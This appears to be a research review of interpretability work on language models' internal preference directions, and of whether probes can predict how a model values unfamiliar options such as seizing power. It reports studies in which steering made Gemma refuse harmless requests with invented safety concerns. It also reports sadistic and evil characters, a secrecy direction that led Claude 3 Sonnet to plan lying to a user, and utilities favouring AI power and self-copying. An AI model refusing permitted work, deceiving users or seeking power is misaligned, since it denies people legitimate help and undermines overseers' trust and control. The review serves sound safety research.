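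Another test reverses a preference that Gemma's developers trained into it. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. They then gave Gemma conversations in which the response complied with the request, and read the probe at the end of the response. By default, harmful conversations scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. With a prompt telling Gemma to play a character who delights in suffering, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder did not show this reversal. It scored harmful conversations 3.23 points lower by default and 1.01 points lower with the same prompt. A control prompt for a character called Aura, who believes it has subjective experience, narrowed the probe's gap without reversing it.

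The reversal appeared in only one of the four conditions. In the other three (the end of the request on either model, and the end of the response on Qwen), the gap between harmful and harmless shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The encoder's gap shrank too, so only the condition with the reversal clearly distinguishes the models' probe from the encoder's. The encoder is also a less purely descriptive comparison than it seems, because the researchers fitted its probe to the same utilities. Its ratings of true and false statements do reverse when the prompt includes an instruction to lie.

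The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, though the researchers fitted it only to choices between tasks. The average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues treat this as a sign that the vector generalises beyond tasks. It could also mean that the vector partly tracks correctness, since "good" and "true" overlapped closely in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The ordering reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar, so the vector does not simply register facts. But the reversal does not show whether the vector tracks preference or correctness, because playing a liar changes both what the model prefers and what it treats as a suitable answer.

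### Pushing along the direction

Steering can show whether the network uses the signal the probe measures. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 150 pairs of tasks, showing each pair in both orders. At layer 23, they added the preference vector to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's. With a push equal to 6% of the typical length of the activations, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the push, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They settled on 6% as the limit for the push after looking at the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but an effect this large does not depend on the choice of limit.

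Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably made the model avoid it, but steering it up did little to make the model choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already rates most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them further.

In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the same kind of steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where Gemma was undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. That paper's probe came from layer 31, but in the later experiments steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, even though layer 32 was the best layer for reading the preference.

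A further experiment suggests why reading and steering work best in different places. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the prompt from one run into the other. Copying any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time, but copying a layer from 35 onwards almost never did. Part of this effect came from position, because the copied activations still reversed 31% of choices after the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same. The rest depended on the preferred task being present. Gemma seems to evaluate each task at that task's own words in the earlier layers, store a decision at the end of the prompt, and act on it by layer 35.

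In open-ended conversation, steering along the direction has broader effects than changing the value of one task would. Steered downwards, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. Steered upwards, it declined some work as beneath it and rated its own willingness at 12 out of 10. Upward steering also raised ratings of how evil its replies were from 3.14 to 4.9 when it was playing the evil character, but left them at 1, the bottom of the scale, in its default role. The direction may therefore represent something like the current character's general stance, and steering at the words for one task may attach that stance to the task.

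On Qwen, the probe predicted preferences better than on Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changed them. At the most responsive of six layers, steering shifted the probability of a choice by 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to 40 times harder than the usual maximum did not increase the effect much. The test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and researchers have found such models hard to steer along a single direction. A probe's direction may also be a poor one to steer along even when the network does use the information. These results therefore don't rule out a causal role for the signal in Qwen, but the evidence for one comes from Gemma alone.

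Even on Gemma, 98–99% of choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues removed this direction from the activations at every token. This held at layer 23, where steering had its greatest effect. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. The researchers favor the explanation that the choice depends on many directions at once, so the others suffice when this one is gone. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. If the first explanation is right, an unfamiliar option could influence the choice through those other directions, and the probe's score would not reflect that influence.

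### Other characters

The evil character raises the question of whose preferences the probe tracks. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities while it played six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. They compared how well those utilities were predicted by the probe fitted to the default assistant and by the assistant's own utilities. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it would roughly reproduce the assistant's utilities.

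The probe did better for all six. For the evil character, whose utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146, the probe's predictions correlated with the character's own utilities at +0.243. The positive sign is informative, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the accuracy is poor. The result is also fragile, because a slightly different probe in the earlier write-up scored −0.16 on the same character.

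When the researchers fitted a probe to each character and tried it on the others, every combination beat the corresponding baseline. But across the six characters, the predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the character the probe was fitted on (0.67 on average) than with those of the character it was supposed to predict (0.43). Variety in the fitting data helped. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, using four characters instead of one raised the average correlation on a left-out character from 0.49 to 0.71.

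These characters exist only in the prompt and leave the network unchanged. Researchers can also train a character into the network itself, which matters more for forecasting what a future version of a system will do. The results for trained characters conflict. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or subtly malicious. The probe beat the baseline on all eleven, at least when they picked the best layer for each.

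The sadistic version of Qwen was trained for the study on 1,485 examples. It picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs and kept nearly all its ability at general knowledge and arithmetic. A probe fitted to the sadist predicted its preferences with a correlation of r = 0.71. But the correlation was −0.10 when the assistant's probe was used to predict the sadist's utilities, and +0.05 in the reverse case, so neither probe was useful on the other model.

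The researchers suggest that the training gave Qwen a partly separate set of preferences, with its own internal format. They also suggest that small models may represent different characters' preferences in a shared space, while larger ones have room to keep them separate. If so, the successful transfer on Llama and Gemma would be a poor guide to more capable systems. The researchers tried only one training recipe on one large model, and refusals made the sadist's utilities noisy, so the cause remains uncertain. Until this is settled, a developer who trains a model further would have to check an old probe against the model's new choices before relying on it, even for kinds of task where it used to be accurate.

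## When do features a network already has fix the value of a new option?

A network would need a general rule to value an unfamiliar kind of option, and the tests on left-out topics could not show whether a network applies one. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum of features, for which we can work out mathematically when the values of old options determine the value of a new one.

### Value as a weighted sum

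Let φ(x) be the list of feature strengths of an option x, and let w be a list of weights, one for each feature. In the linear value model, the value of the option is

V(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The formula resembles a linear probe, except that w describes how the network itself values things, whereas a probe's weights are estimated by researchers. Suppose a network has one feature for how much people would approve of an option, with weight 2, and another for how much power the option would give the network, with weight −1. An option with approval 3 and power 4 is then worth 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, even if the network has never encountered anything like it.

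Language models can learn a rule of this kind. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, for example between two washing machines described by five attributes such as price and noise. Each character had a randomly drawn weight for each attribute, which the training data revealed only through the character's choices. The researchers then had the models choose between new pairs of randomly generated objects and estimated the weights from those choices. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the estimated weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.92. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew which five attributes mattered and could vary them freely.

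In general, predicting a new option's value this way rests on three assumptions:

1. Coverage. The list of features includes everything that affects the network's choice. If every known option is reversible, the weight on irreversibility multiplies zero each time and leaves no trace in the choices. The first irreversible option could then be worth far more or less than its other features suggest.
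2. Identification. Only one set of weights fits the values of the known options.
3. Linearity. The same sum still holds for feature strengths and combinations that none of the known options has.

Known options can fix a new option's value even when they don't fix every weight. If the new option's feature list is a linear combination of known lists, its value is the same combination of their values, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose the features are approval and power, in that order, and the known options (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) have values 1, 3 and 0. The new option (2, 2) equals (2, 1) + (1, 2) − (1, 1), so its value is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. Fitted utilities have no fixed zero, so for them the multiples must also add up to 1, as they do here. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves a similar result, that the effects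 of untried interventions on a system are predictable if the interventions are linear combinations of ones already observed. The proof assumes that the effects add up.

### Two features that always go together

Now suppose that approval and power are equal in every known option. The options are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with values 1, 2 and 3. Someone then proposes (0, 5), an option that nobody approves of but that brings a lot of power.

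| Weights (approval, power) | Value of (1, 1) | Value of (2, 2) | Value of (3, 3) | Value of (0, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −5 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the known values perfectly, but the new option, (0, 5), can have any value depending on which weights are used. More options with two equal features would not narrow this down, because every such pair of weights gives (4, 4) a value of 4, and likewise for other options of this kind. A probe could therefore keep passing tests on held-out options with equal features while the value of (0, 5) remained completely undetermined.

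A researcher who fits a probe may not notice the tie, because the software returns a single answer. Assume that the probe can read both features directly and has no constant. Ridge regression, the method behind the task-preference probes, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of α(w₁² + w₂²). Swapping the two weights changes neither part, so at the minimum they are equal. If both are s, the quantity to minimise is

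14(1 − 2s)² + 2αs²

where 14 is 1² + 2² + 3². The minimum lies at s = 14/(28 + α). With a light penalty of α = 0.1, each weight is about 0.498, and the new option scores 2.49.

This calculation doesn't use the network's actual weights. A network that values (0, 5) at 5 and one that values it at −5 have the same three known values, so they get the same probe and the same score. The answer of about 2.5 comes from the penalty, which is smallest when the weight is split equally between features that vary together.

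Even that answer depends on the units in which the network records power. If the numbers for power are doubled, the known options become (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the new one becomes (0, 10). The lightly penalised weights are now close to 0.2 and 0.4, so the new option scores about 4, although the network's preferences haven't changed.

Real probes have many more weights to fit. The Gemma probe had more weights than tasks to fit them on, so the penalty determined the weights along at least 1,376 independent directions. The probe still predicted preferences on left-out topics, presumably because those tasks vary in much the same ways as the fitting tasks. If an option differed from all of these tasks along one of the directions the data left undetermined, its score would depend more on the penalty than on the network.

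The network may have resolved the tie as the probe did. Gradient descent, which trains most networks through many small adjustments, also favours small, spread-out weights in some settings, as Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) explain in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* But the network's division of the weight depends on how strongly it represented each feature during training, while the probe's depends on how strongly each feature appears in the layer that researchers later read. These divisions could easily differ, and some game-playing agents have followed only one of two features that occurred together in training.

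People who infer human preferences face the same tie between explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Nobody concludes that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. To break the tie, Wojtowicz et al. have a language model propose 10 or 15 reasons people might sensibly have for choices in a given field, such as privacy in moral dilemmas, and push the fitted weights towards those. This improved predictions of people's held-out choices. The method adds an assumption about what people care about, and the corresponding assumption about a neural network would be harder to defend.

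Unlimited data does not remove the problem either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied algorithms that infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour or from comparisons between courses of action. The reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a situation, an action and the resulting situation. They proved that even infinitely many comparisons between courses of action that start where the agent starts do not constrain the rewards of steps the agent can't reach. In their model, each step has its own reward and steps share no features, so the rewards of reachable steps give no information about the rewards of unreachable ones. Shared features could provide that information.

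A change in the environment can also expose an ambiguity that made no difference before. Suppose that pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1, of 2 and 0, or of 10 and −8 all average 1, so an agent that maximises average reward acts identically under all three. If the button is then rewired so that it always opens room A, pressing it is worth 1, 2 or 10, depending on the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any expected reward, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the situation an action leads to. They suggest gathering data from several environments, which is another way to stop features from varying together.

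### Breaking the tie

In the example, one option in which approval and power differ is enough to determine the weights. If the network values (0, 3) at 3, the weights must be (0, 1), so it values (0, 5) at 5. When there are many features and an option with every feature at zero need not have a value of zero, the smallest sufficient set is one starting option plus, for each feature, another option that differs from it only in that feature.

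The two features have to differ by a reasonable amount in some measured option, because measured utilities contain errors. Suppose the only additional option is (3, 3.1). Its value is 3 + 0.1w₂, so an error of 0.1 in measuring it shifts the estimate of w₂ by 1 and the estimate for (0, 5) by 5. If the additional option were (0, 3) instead, the same error would shift the estimate for (0, 5) by only about 0.17.

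Options in which power and approval vary independently need not be dangerous. For example, an assistant could choose whether to take over a shared calendar against a colleague's wishes. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* already vary in how much power they would give an AI. But a weight estimated from choices about calendars predicts the value of seizing a power station only if value remains linear in the features far beyond the range of those choices.

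Atkinson and colleagues also asked their models for their weights, without ever training them to answer such questions. Early in training, the large model's choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated with those behind its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can act on a rule for some time before it can describe it. Checking a report normally requires the model's choices, which are missing for a new option. The researchers therefore looked for an internal sign of accuracy. They found that models that reported accurately relied on more similar parts of their learned weights for choosing and for reporting (an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for models that reported inaccurately).

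Researchers can also intervene on a single feature inside the network. They could take an option at (2, 2), add one unit along the power direction, and observe how much more or less often the network chooses it. Under the linear model, this changes the option's value by exactly w₂. The test doesn't require offering the network any unapproved power.

The intervention requires a direction that represents power alone. Researchers can't get one from options in which power always accompanies approval, so they need other material, such as stories about people who seize power against others' wishes. They also can't identify the right direction by its effect on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this is so when changes to the activations are small. If some changes don't affect the output, adding any of them to a steering direction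 produces a different direction with the same effect.

Even when the power direction is cleanly isolated, intervening on it can create activations unlike any the network has produced. In the example, all the network's past activations lie on the line where approval equals power, and the intervention moves the activation to (2, 3), off that line. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such departures are hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found departures from the natural range in three widely used kinds of intervention on real networks. Many of these are harmless because the difference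 has no effect in later layers. Others could activate a pathway that never operates on ordinary inputs, so the network's choice would reflect that pathway instead of its usual weight on power.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect interventions that get the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test sentences, so they knew exactly which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. The tasks were grammatical, such as choosing between "he" and "she". On the he/she task, two common measures of how far an activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes. A test that forces later activations back into their usual ranges did much better, except when each activation stayed within its own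 range and only the combination was unusual.

In two families of unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual activations outside their usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, that share was about 30% on one task when the researchers searched for a direction while excluding the directions known to carry the answer. Ordinary interventions may therefore be fairly safe, while searching hard for a direction that works is riskier.

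One response is to steer along the curved surface where natural activations lie, rather than in a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does. This can't break the tie here, because natural activations never separate approval from power, so an intervention that stays among them won't either. But an unusual activation may be less of a problem for a new option than for a familiar one. If the option (0, 5) ever arose, it would itself push the network away from the activations that familiar options produce, and any hidden pathway this triggered would become part of how the network really chooses. The intervention is informative if it produces roughly the activation that the real option would, which researchers can partly check by showing the network a description of the option.

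### When power counts both ways

A network might assign positive value to power when someone has authorised it and negative value otherwise. Let a be 1 for an authorised option and −1 for an unauthorised one, let p be the amount of power, and let the option's value be V = a × p. Authorised options with power 1 and 2 are then worth 1 and 2, and unauthorised ones are worth −1 and −2. No weighted sum of a and p fits all four, because more power raises the value of authorised options and lowers the value of unauthorised ones. The best fit gives authorisation a weight of 1.5 and power a weight of zero, so it values an unauthorised option with power 10 at −1.5 instead of −10.

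The fit to those four options is visibly poor, so the researcher would at least have a warning. If all the known options are authorised, the researcher gets no such warning, because the rule V = p fits them perfectly. The rule gives the same unauthorised option a value of +10.

Researchers can make value a weighted sum again by adding the product a × p as a feature, so a linear model can account for interactions between features. But a hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds a weight that researchers must determine from the data.

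If every training example of power is authorised, "power is good" and "authorised power is good" fit the data equally well, and the value a network gives to unauthorised power depends on which rule it learns. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies this kind of case, where features take two values and training leaves out part of the possible inputs. It proves that several simple types of network learn the rule of lowest degree, meaning the one that multiplies the fewest features together. Such a network would also value unauthorised power, because authorisation never made a difference in training. The tendency is weaker in some other architectures and at very high learning rates.

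Lippl and Stachenfeld reach a related conclusion for models that learn weights on top of fixed features, when the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can assign a value to each component and combination of components that appeared in training, and its response to a new input is the sum of the values for those the input contains. If the input is a pair of components that never appeared together in training, the model can only add their separate values, so it cannot capture any effect specific to the pair.

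When options have three components, the features a network already has may not fix the value of a new combination. In one of the researchers' tasks, a context determines which of two other features decides the answer. The models had met each feature in each context, though some pairs of features had never occurred together, so they could have learned the correct rule. When the researchers left out the largest group of pairs, some models got every new case right and others got every one wrong. The models that failed had relied on the context alone, which predicted two thirds of the training answers. Deep image-recognition networks also did worse than chance on this version, but better than chance when fewer pairs were missing. A network could take a similar shortcut with authorisation. If most unauthorised acts in its training were also bad for other reasons, it could learn that they are bad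 without learning that more power makes them worse.

### Known features in new combinations

Even when the parts of an option simply add up, a network may not add them correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models on pairs of items with hidden values from −4 to 4, where the right answer was the sum. In one case, every training pair contained an item worth zero. The models learned those pairs perfectly and then underestimated all the new sums by the same factor. The cause is that part of the representation encodes each pair as a whole, and training puts some of the weight there, where it is no use for a new pair. If each item takes up 40% of the representation and the pair as a whole 20%, the factor is

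m = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67

so two items worth 3 each come out at 4 instead of 6. Greater variety in the training pairs brings the factor closer to 1. Deep networks trained on images showed the same shrinkage, with the order of the sums largely intact. For value, this would mean that a network often ranks new combinations correctly while underrating how good or bad the extreme ones are.

Experiments on image models also suggest that variety is the main requirement. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of training data separately from the number of different feature combinations in it. Recognition of new combinations depended on this variety, and more data of the same kind was not enough. With greater variety, the models tended to develop representations in which each feature contributes a separate component.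 The researchers proved that this structure allows perfect generalisation from a few combinations.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, assumes that linear probes fitted on any suitable subset of feature combinations recognise the features correctly in all the rest, and make consistent predictions whichever subset they were fitted on. For features with two values and standard training, the representation must then be a sum of one component per feature, and changing different features must shift it in perpendicular directions. Existing models only partly have this structure. Sums of separate components accounted for about 40–60% of the variation in their activations, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Models closer to this structure recognised new combinations more accurately.

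These experiments test whether a model recognises what is in a picture, but they also bear on value because w·φ(x) needs the right φ(x) as well as the right weights. If a network misrepresents "unapproved" and "powerful" when they first occur together, correct weights will still give a wrong value. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests how this could happen in a network whose representations otherwise look additive. The network may have built additive representations only for the combinations it has encountered, just as a lookup table can have perfectly regular entries but none for anything new. So features that add up across familiar options may not add up for an unfamiliar one.

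### Beyond the range of the data

The option (0, 5) combines approval and power in a new way, and both amounts lie outside the range of 1 to 3 that the known options cover. An option such as (1, 3) is new only in its combination. That case is easier to handle if the effects of the two features add up, even if each effect is nonlinear. *Engression* (2023) cites work by Dong and Ma on such additive functions when the range of each feature barely shifts, and describes the theory of extrapolation for nonlinear models in general as quite limited.

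A network's output outside its training range depends on how the network is built. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, the output of such a network soon follows a straight line. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and confirmed it in experiments on networks of other sizes, where it often happened close to the training data. If the value of power levels off as power grows, a ReLU network may learn the curve within its training range and then continue in a straight line beyond it.

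Linearity along each direction from the origin is weaker than the linearity a researcher needs, because the slope can differ between directions. Xu and colleagues show that a network will learn a weighted sum that holds everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin, including negative ones. When one feature was constant in the data or some features had only one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. Their example of missing directions is a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Three well-chosen options identify the weights if value is known to be a weighted sum, but a ReLU network trained on only those three could still behave differently elsewhere.

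Modern language models also rescale their activations to a standard size at many points, using layer normalisation or a close variant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks a single such step keeps the average output within fixed bounds, however extreme the input. In small experiments, the outputs of networks without the step continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. A linear probe has no upper limit of its own, but the activations it reads may stop growing, so an option with a hundred times more power than any known one might score about the same as one with three times more.

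As inputs become less familiar in content, a network's outputs often drift instead towards the best guess it could make without using the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this pattern when they tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with unfamiliar inputs such as noisy photographs or sketches in place of photographs. They traced it to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that match these layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrinks and the output depends mostly on constants that are the same for every input. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network.

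This drift to a constant can be consistent with the straight lines that ReLU networks produce, because the drift appears when an input resembles nothing from training and the straight lines appear when familiar features grow larger. An attempt to seize power could be extreme in both ways, and it is unclear from the theory which effect would dominate.

For a network trained to predict value with squared error, the best prediction without any information about an option is the average value in training. That average is 2 in the approval-and-power example, close to the 2.5 that ridge regression gives. A middling score for an unfamiliar option could therefore mean that the network assigns it a moderate value, that the probe has split the weight between two features, or that the network has extracted almost nothing from the description. Kang and colleagues chose rewards so that drifting toward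 the average leads to a cautious choice. Their networks learned to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, guessing a label at random earns −3.5 on average, so a network that drifts toward predicting this average for every label will abstain.

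## Can a model's attitude to power or resources be read from its features?

The calculations about approval and power gave the network an assumed weight for power. Researchers have tried to find out how real language models weigh it, because a system that seeks power, whether as an end or a means, may try to take it from people. Some studies compare a model's choices with how much power each option would bring. Others look inside a model for directions that represent power. To read a model's attitude to power from its features, researchers would have to show that the model values an option more (or less) when it represents the option as giving more power.

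### Power scores and choices

Mazeika and colleagues scored each of their outcomes by how much power it would give an AI, distinguishing coercive power, which depends on physical force, from non-coercive power. They then correlated these scores with each model's fitted utilities. A positive correlation means the model tends to prefer outcomes that would give an AI more power.

Across models, utilities had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power, regardless of capability. For coercive power, the correlation became strongly negative in more capable models, although a few capable models still had high positive correlations. A single weight for power would hide this difference. For outcomes that involve copying an AI, some models' utilities had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the product of how similar the copy is and how much the outcome helps it spread.

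These results relate choices to labels the researchers attached to the outcomes. They don't involve any internal feature for power, and a model could produce them without caring about power. For example, the outcomes include becoming Chief Technology Officer of Google and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The first job brings more power, but also more money and prestige, so a model that cared only about prestige would appear to like power. Similarly, a model that dislikes violence would appear to dislike coercive power.

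Money is easier to isolate. The same set includes receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, which differ in little except the amount. Mazeika and colleagues did not fit a separate curve for the value of money, but for amounts of other goods, such as human lives or years of wellbeing, they found that utility often follows

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the amount and a and b are constants for each good. Under this formula, going from 10 to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If money works the same way, its value is a weighted sum only when the feature is the logarithm of the amount. A probe that extended a straight line from small sums would greatly overrate large ones.

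*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) remeasures models' utilities in five deployment contexts, using 50 outcomes that cover money, AI agency, the concentration of power and self-preservation, and reports that context changes models' preferences. A correlation found with survey questions that give no context may therefore not hold when the model is deployed.

A model that prefers an outcome also won't necessarily work for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing the outcomes. They preferred entries written for a high-utility outcome over entries written for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, because those written after an explicit appeal for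 effort beat those written without one 76.8% of the time. The outcomes concerned lives saved and public policies, so the result may not apply to power for the model itself. Entries written for harmful outcomes did worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome attached. So an aversion to coercive power might affect a model's work even if a mild attraction to other kinds of power did not.

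### Power as a means

A model might value access to a company's servers in itself, or only because access helps it finish a task. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and access raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, so access is worth 5 as a means. If the company cancels the task, that value falls to zero, but a probe that had learned to add 5 for access would still add it. Power is useful for so many goals that this problem could affect almost any measurement of how much a model values it.

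Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In a scenario about promotion, for example, someone who works hard might have a 70% chance of promotion, and someone who doesn't might have a 20% chance. If promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, working hard should be worth 7 and not working hard 2. The researchers elicited models' utilities for all four states, found the values for the two final states that best reproduced them, and measured the remaining error. This error was much smaller in larger models, as it should be if they value the starting states for what they lead to.

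When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the error stayed high. They take this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means. However, if a model had accepted the reversed probabilities and valued hard work only as a means, its utilities would have reversed to 2 and 7, and the error would have been low. So the result shows that models' utilities match how the world usually works, but not that they change when the consequences do. A model could have learned from human writing that hard work and promotion are both good, without deriving one value from the other. A more direct test would tell the model that the company now awards promotions by lottery, and check whether hard work loses value. To test power the same way, researchers could tell the model that the server access expires before anyone can use it.

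A model that values power as a means may still not seek it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that an agent might be averse to the act of seeking power. If having power is worth 5 as a means but seeking it is worth −8, the total is −3 and the agent won't seek it. The paper also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. The two often happen together when agents want different things, but a model could have quite different attitudes to them.

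### Directions for power

Researchers have looked for representations of power inside language models since at least 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*. They worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-2 models and used short scenarios ranked by how much power they involve, covering ten kinds of power, including economic, military and expert power. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the activations that separates scenarios with more power from those with less. Pairs of scenarios with a larger gap in power produced directions that generalised better. This is evidence that the models represented power, but it does not show whether a model would choose the option with more power.

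In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues looked for a direction for utility, using pairs of scenarios in which one is better than the other. Utility here means how good a scenario is by human standards, which need not match the model's own preferences. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe to two classes, gave the most accurate direction, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the text the model wrote. Taking the difference between the two classes' averages worked best overall.

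Zou and colleagues also combined features, which is close to what a prediction about a new option would require. They defined risk as the expected size of a loss. For example, a 10% chance of an outcome worth −50, with no loss otherwise, is a risk of 5. For each scenario, they had another model write five plausible consequences, then calculated the risk from internal readings of probability and utility. They compared this with a direct internal reading of risk, and the two correlated clearly, especially in earlier layers. But the researchers combined the readings themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model calculates risk this way. All three readings might also reflect a general impression of how alarming the scenario is. And both risk and utility were already familiar concepts to the model.

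The power direction could also serve as a monitor. It responded when a model with its safety training removed wrote about threatening children with a gun. A similar direction for immorality did too, but it also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers warn that it may not reliably track intent.

Their strongest evidence about behaviour comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that separately score progress, power and immoral acts. They trained small additions to the weights of two LLaMA-2 models to push activations towards or away from power-seeking and immorality, then averaged the scores over 30 games. Pushing away lowered the smaller model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and the larger model's from 105.4 to 99.9. Pushing towards raised the power scores only to 108.0 and 105.5. Immorality scores moved in the same direction as power, so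 the models may have avoided power because they were avoiding harmful acts. The intervention also changed the player's general disposition without isolating how much power a particular move would bring, so it can't show how much that power added to the move's value.

Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody chose in advance. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a very long list. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, this method found directions that respond to manipulation, treacherous turns, and people who hide their strength while biding their time. Much of the text that activates them is unrelated to AI, such as office advice about impressing a boss and stories of revenge. When researchers held a direction for secrecy at five times its usual maximum, the model planned to lie to a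 user.

So these directions can influence what a model writes as well as reflect what it reads. But a description of a coup could activate the same directions in a model that opposes coups as in one that favours them. Asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself also activated a direction for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The model might use that direction only to explain that it isn't such an AI.

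### Steering towards power-seeking

Researchers often test steering methods on power-seeking, usually with a direction derived from a contrast between two roles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts an instruction to answer as someone who wants as much power and influence as possible with one describing someone who values humility and collaboration and thinks that excessive power can corrupt. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction for power-seeking that also runs from humble to arrogant and from cooperative to competitive. Steering along it could therefore make a model boastful without making it value power more.

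The scoring has a similar problem. *DISCO* (2025) has a judge score the model's answers on a four-point scale. An answer that accepts power on ethical conditions gets a 3, and one that accepts it without considering ethical risks gets a 4. A steering method can therefore raise the score by removing ethical caveats, even if the model is no more willing to accept power. The instructions also count answers that acknowledge the value of having power, which a political scientist might do without wanting any. *Cortex* (2026) still uses a similar scale, though it first checks that the answer is meaningful, so steering can't score well by producing nonsense.

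These methods measure a model's statements about power, usually after it has been pushed towards a role, and they don't compare its choices between options. Steering along such directions is also unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of prompting a model to obtain a direction. All seven worked on average, but the effects varied widely and were often the opposite of what was intended on individual examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that success can depend on the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. If steering fails to make a model seek power, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is indifferent to it.

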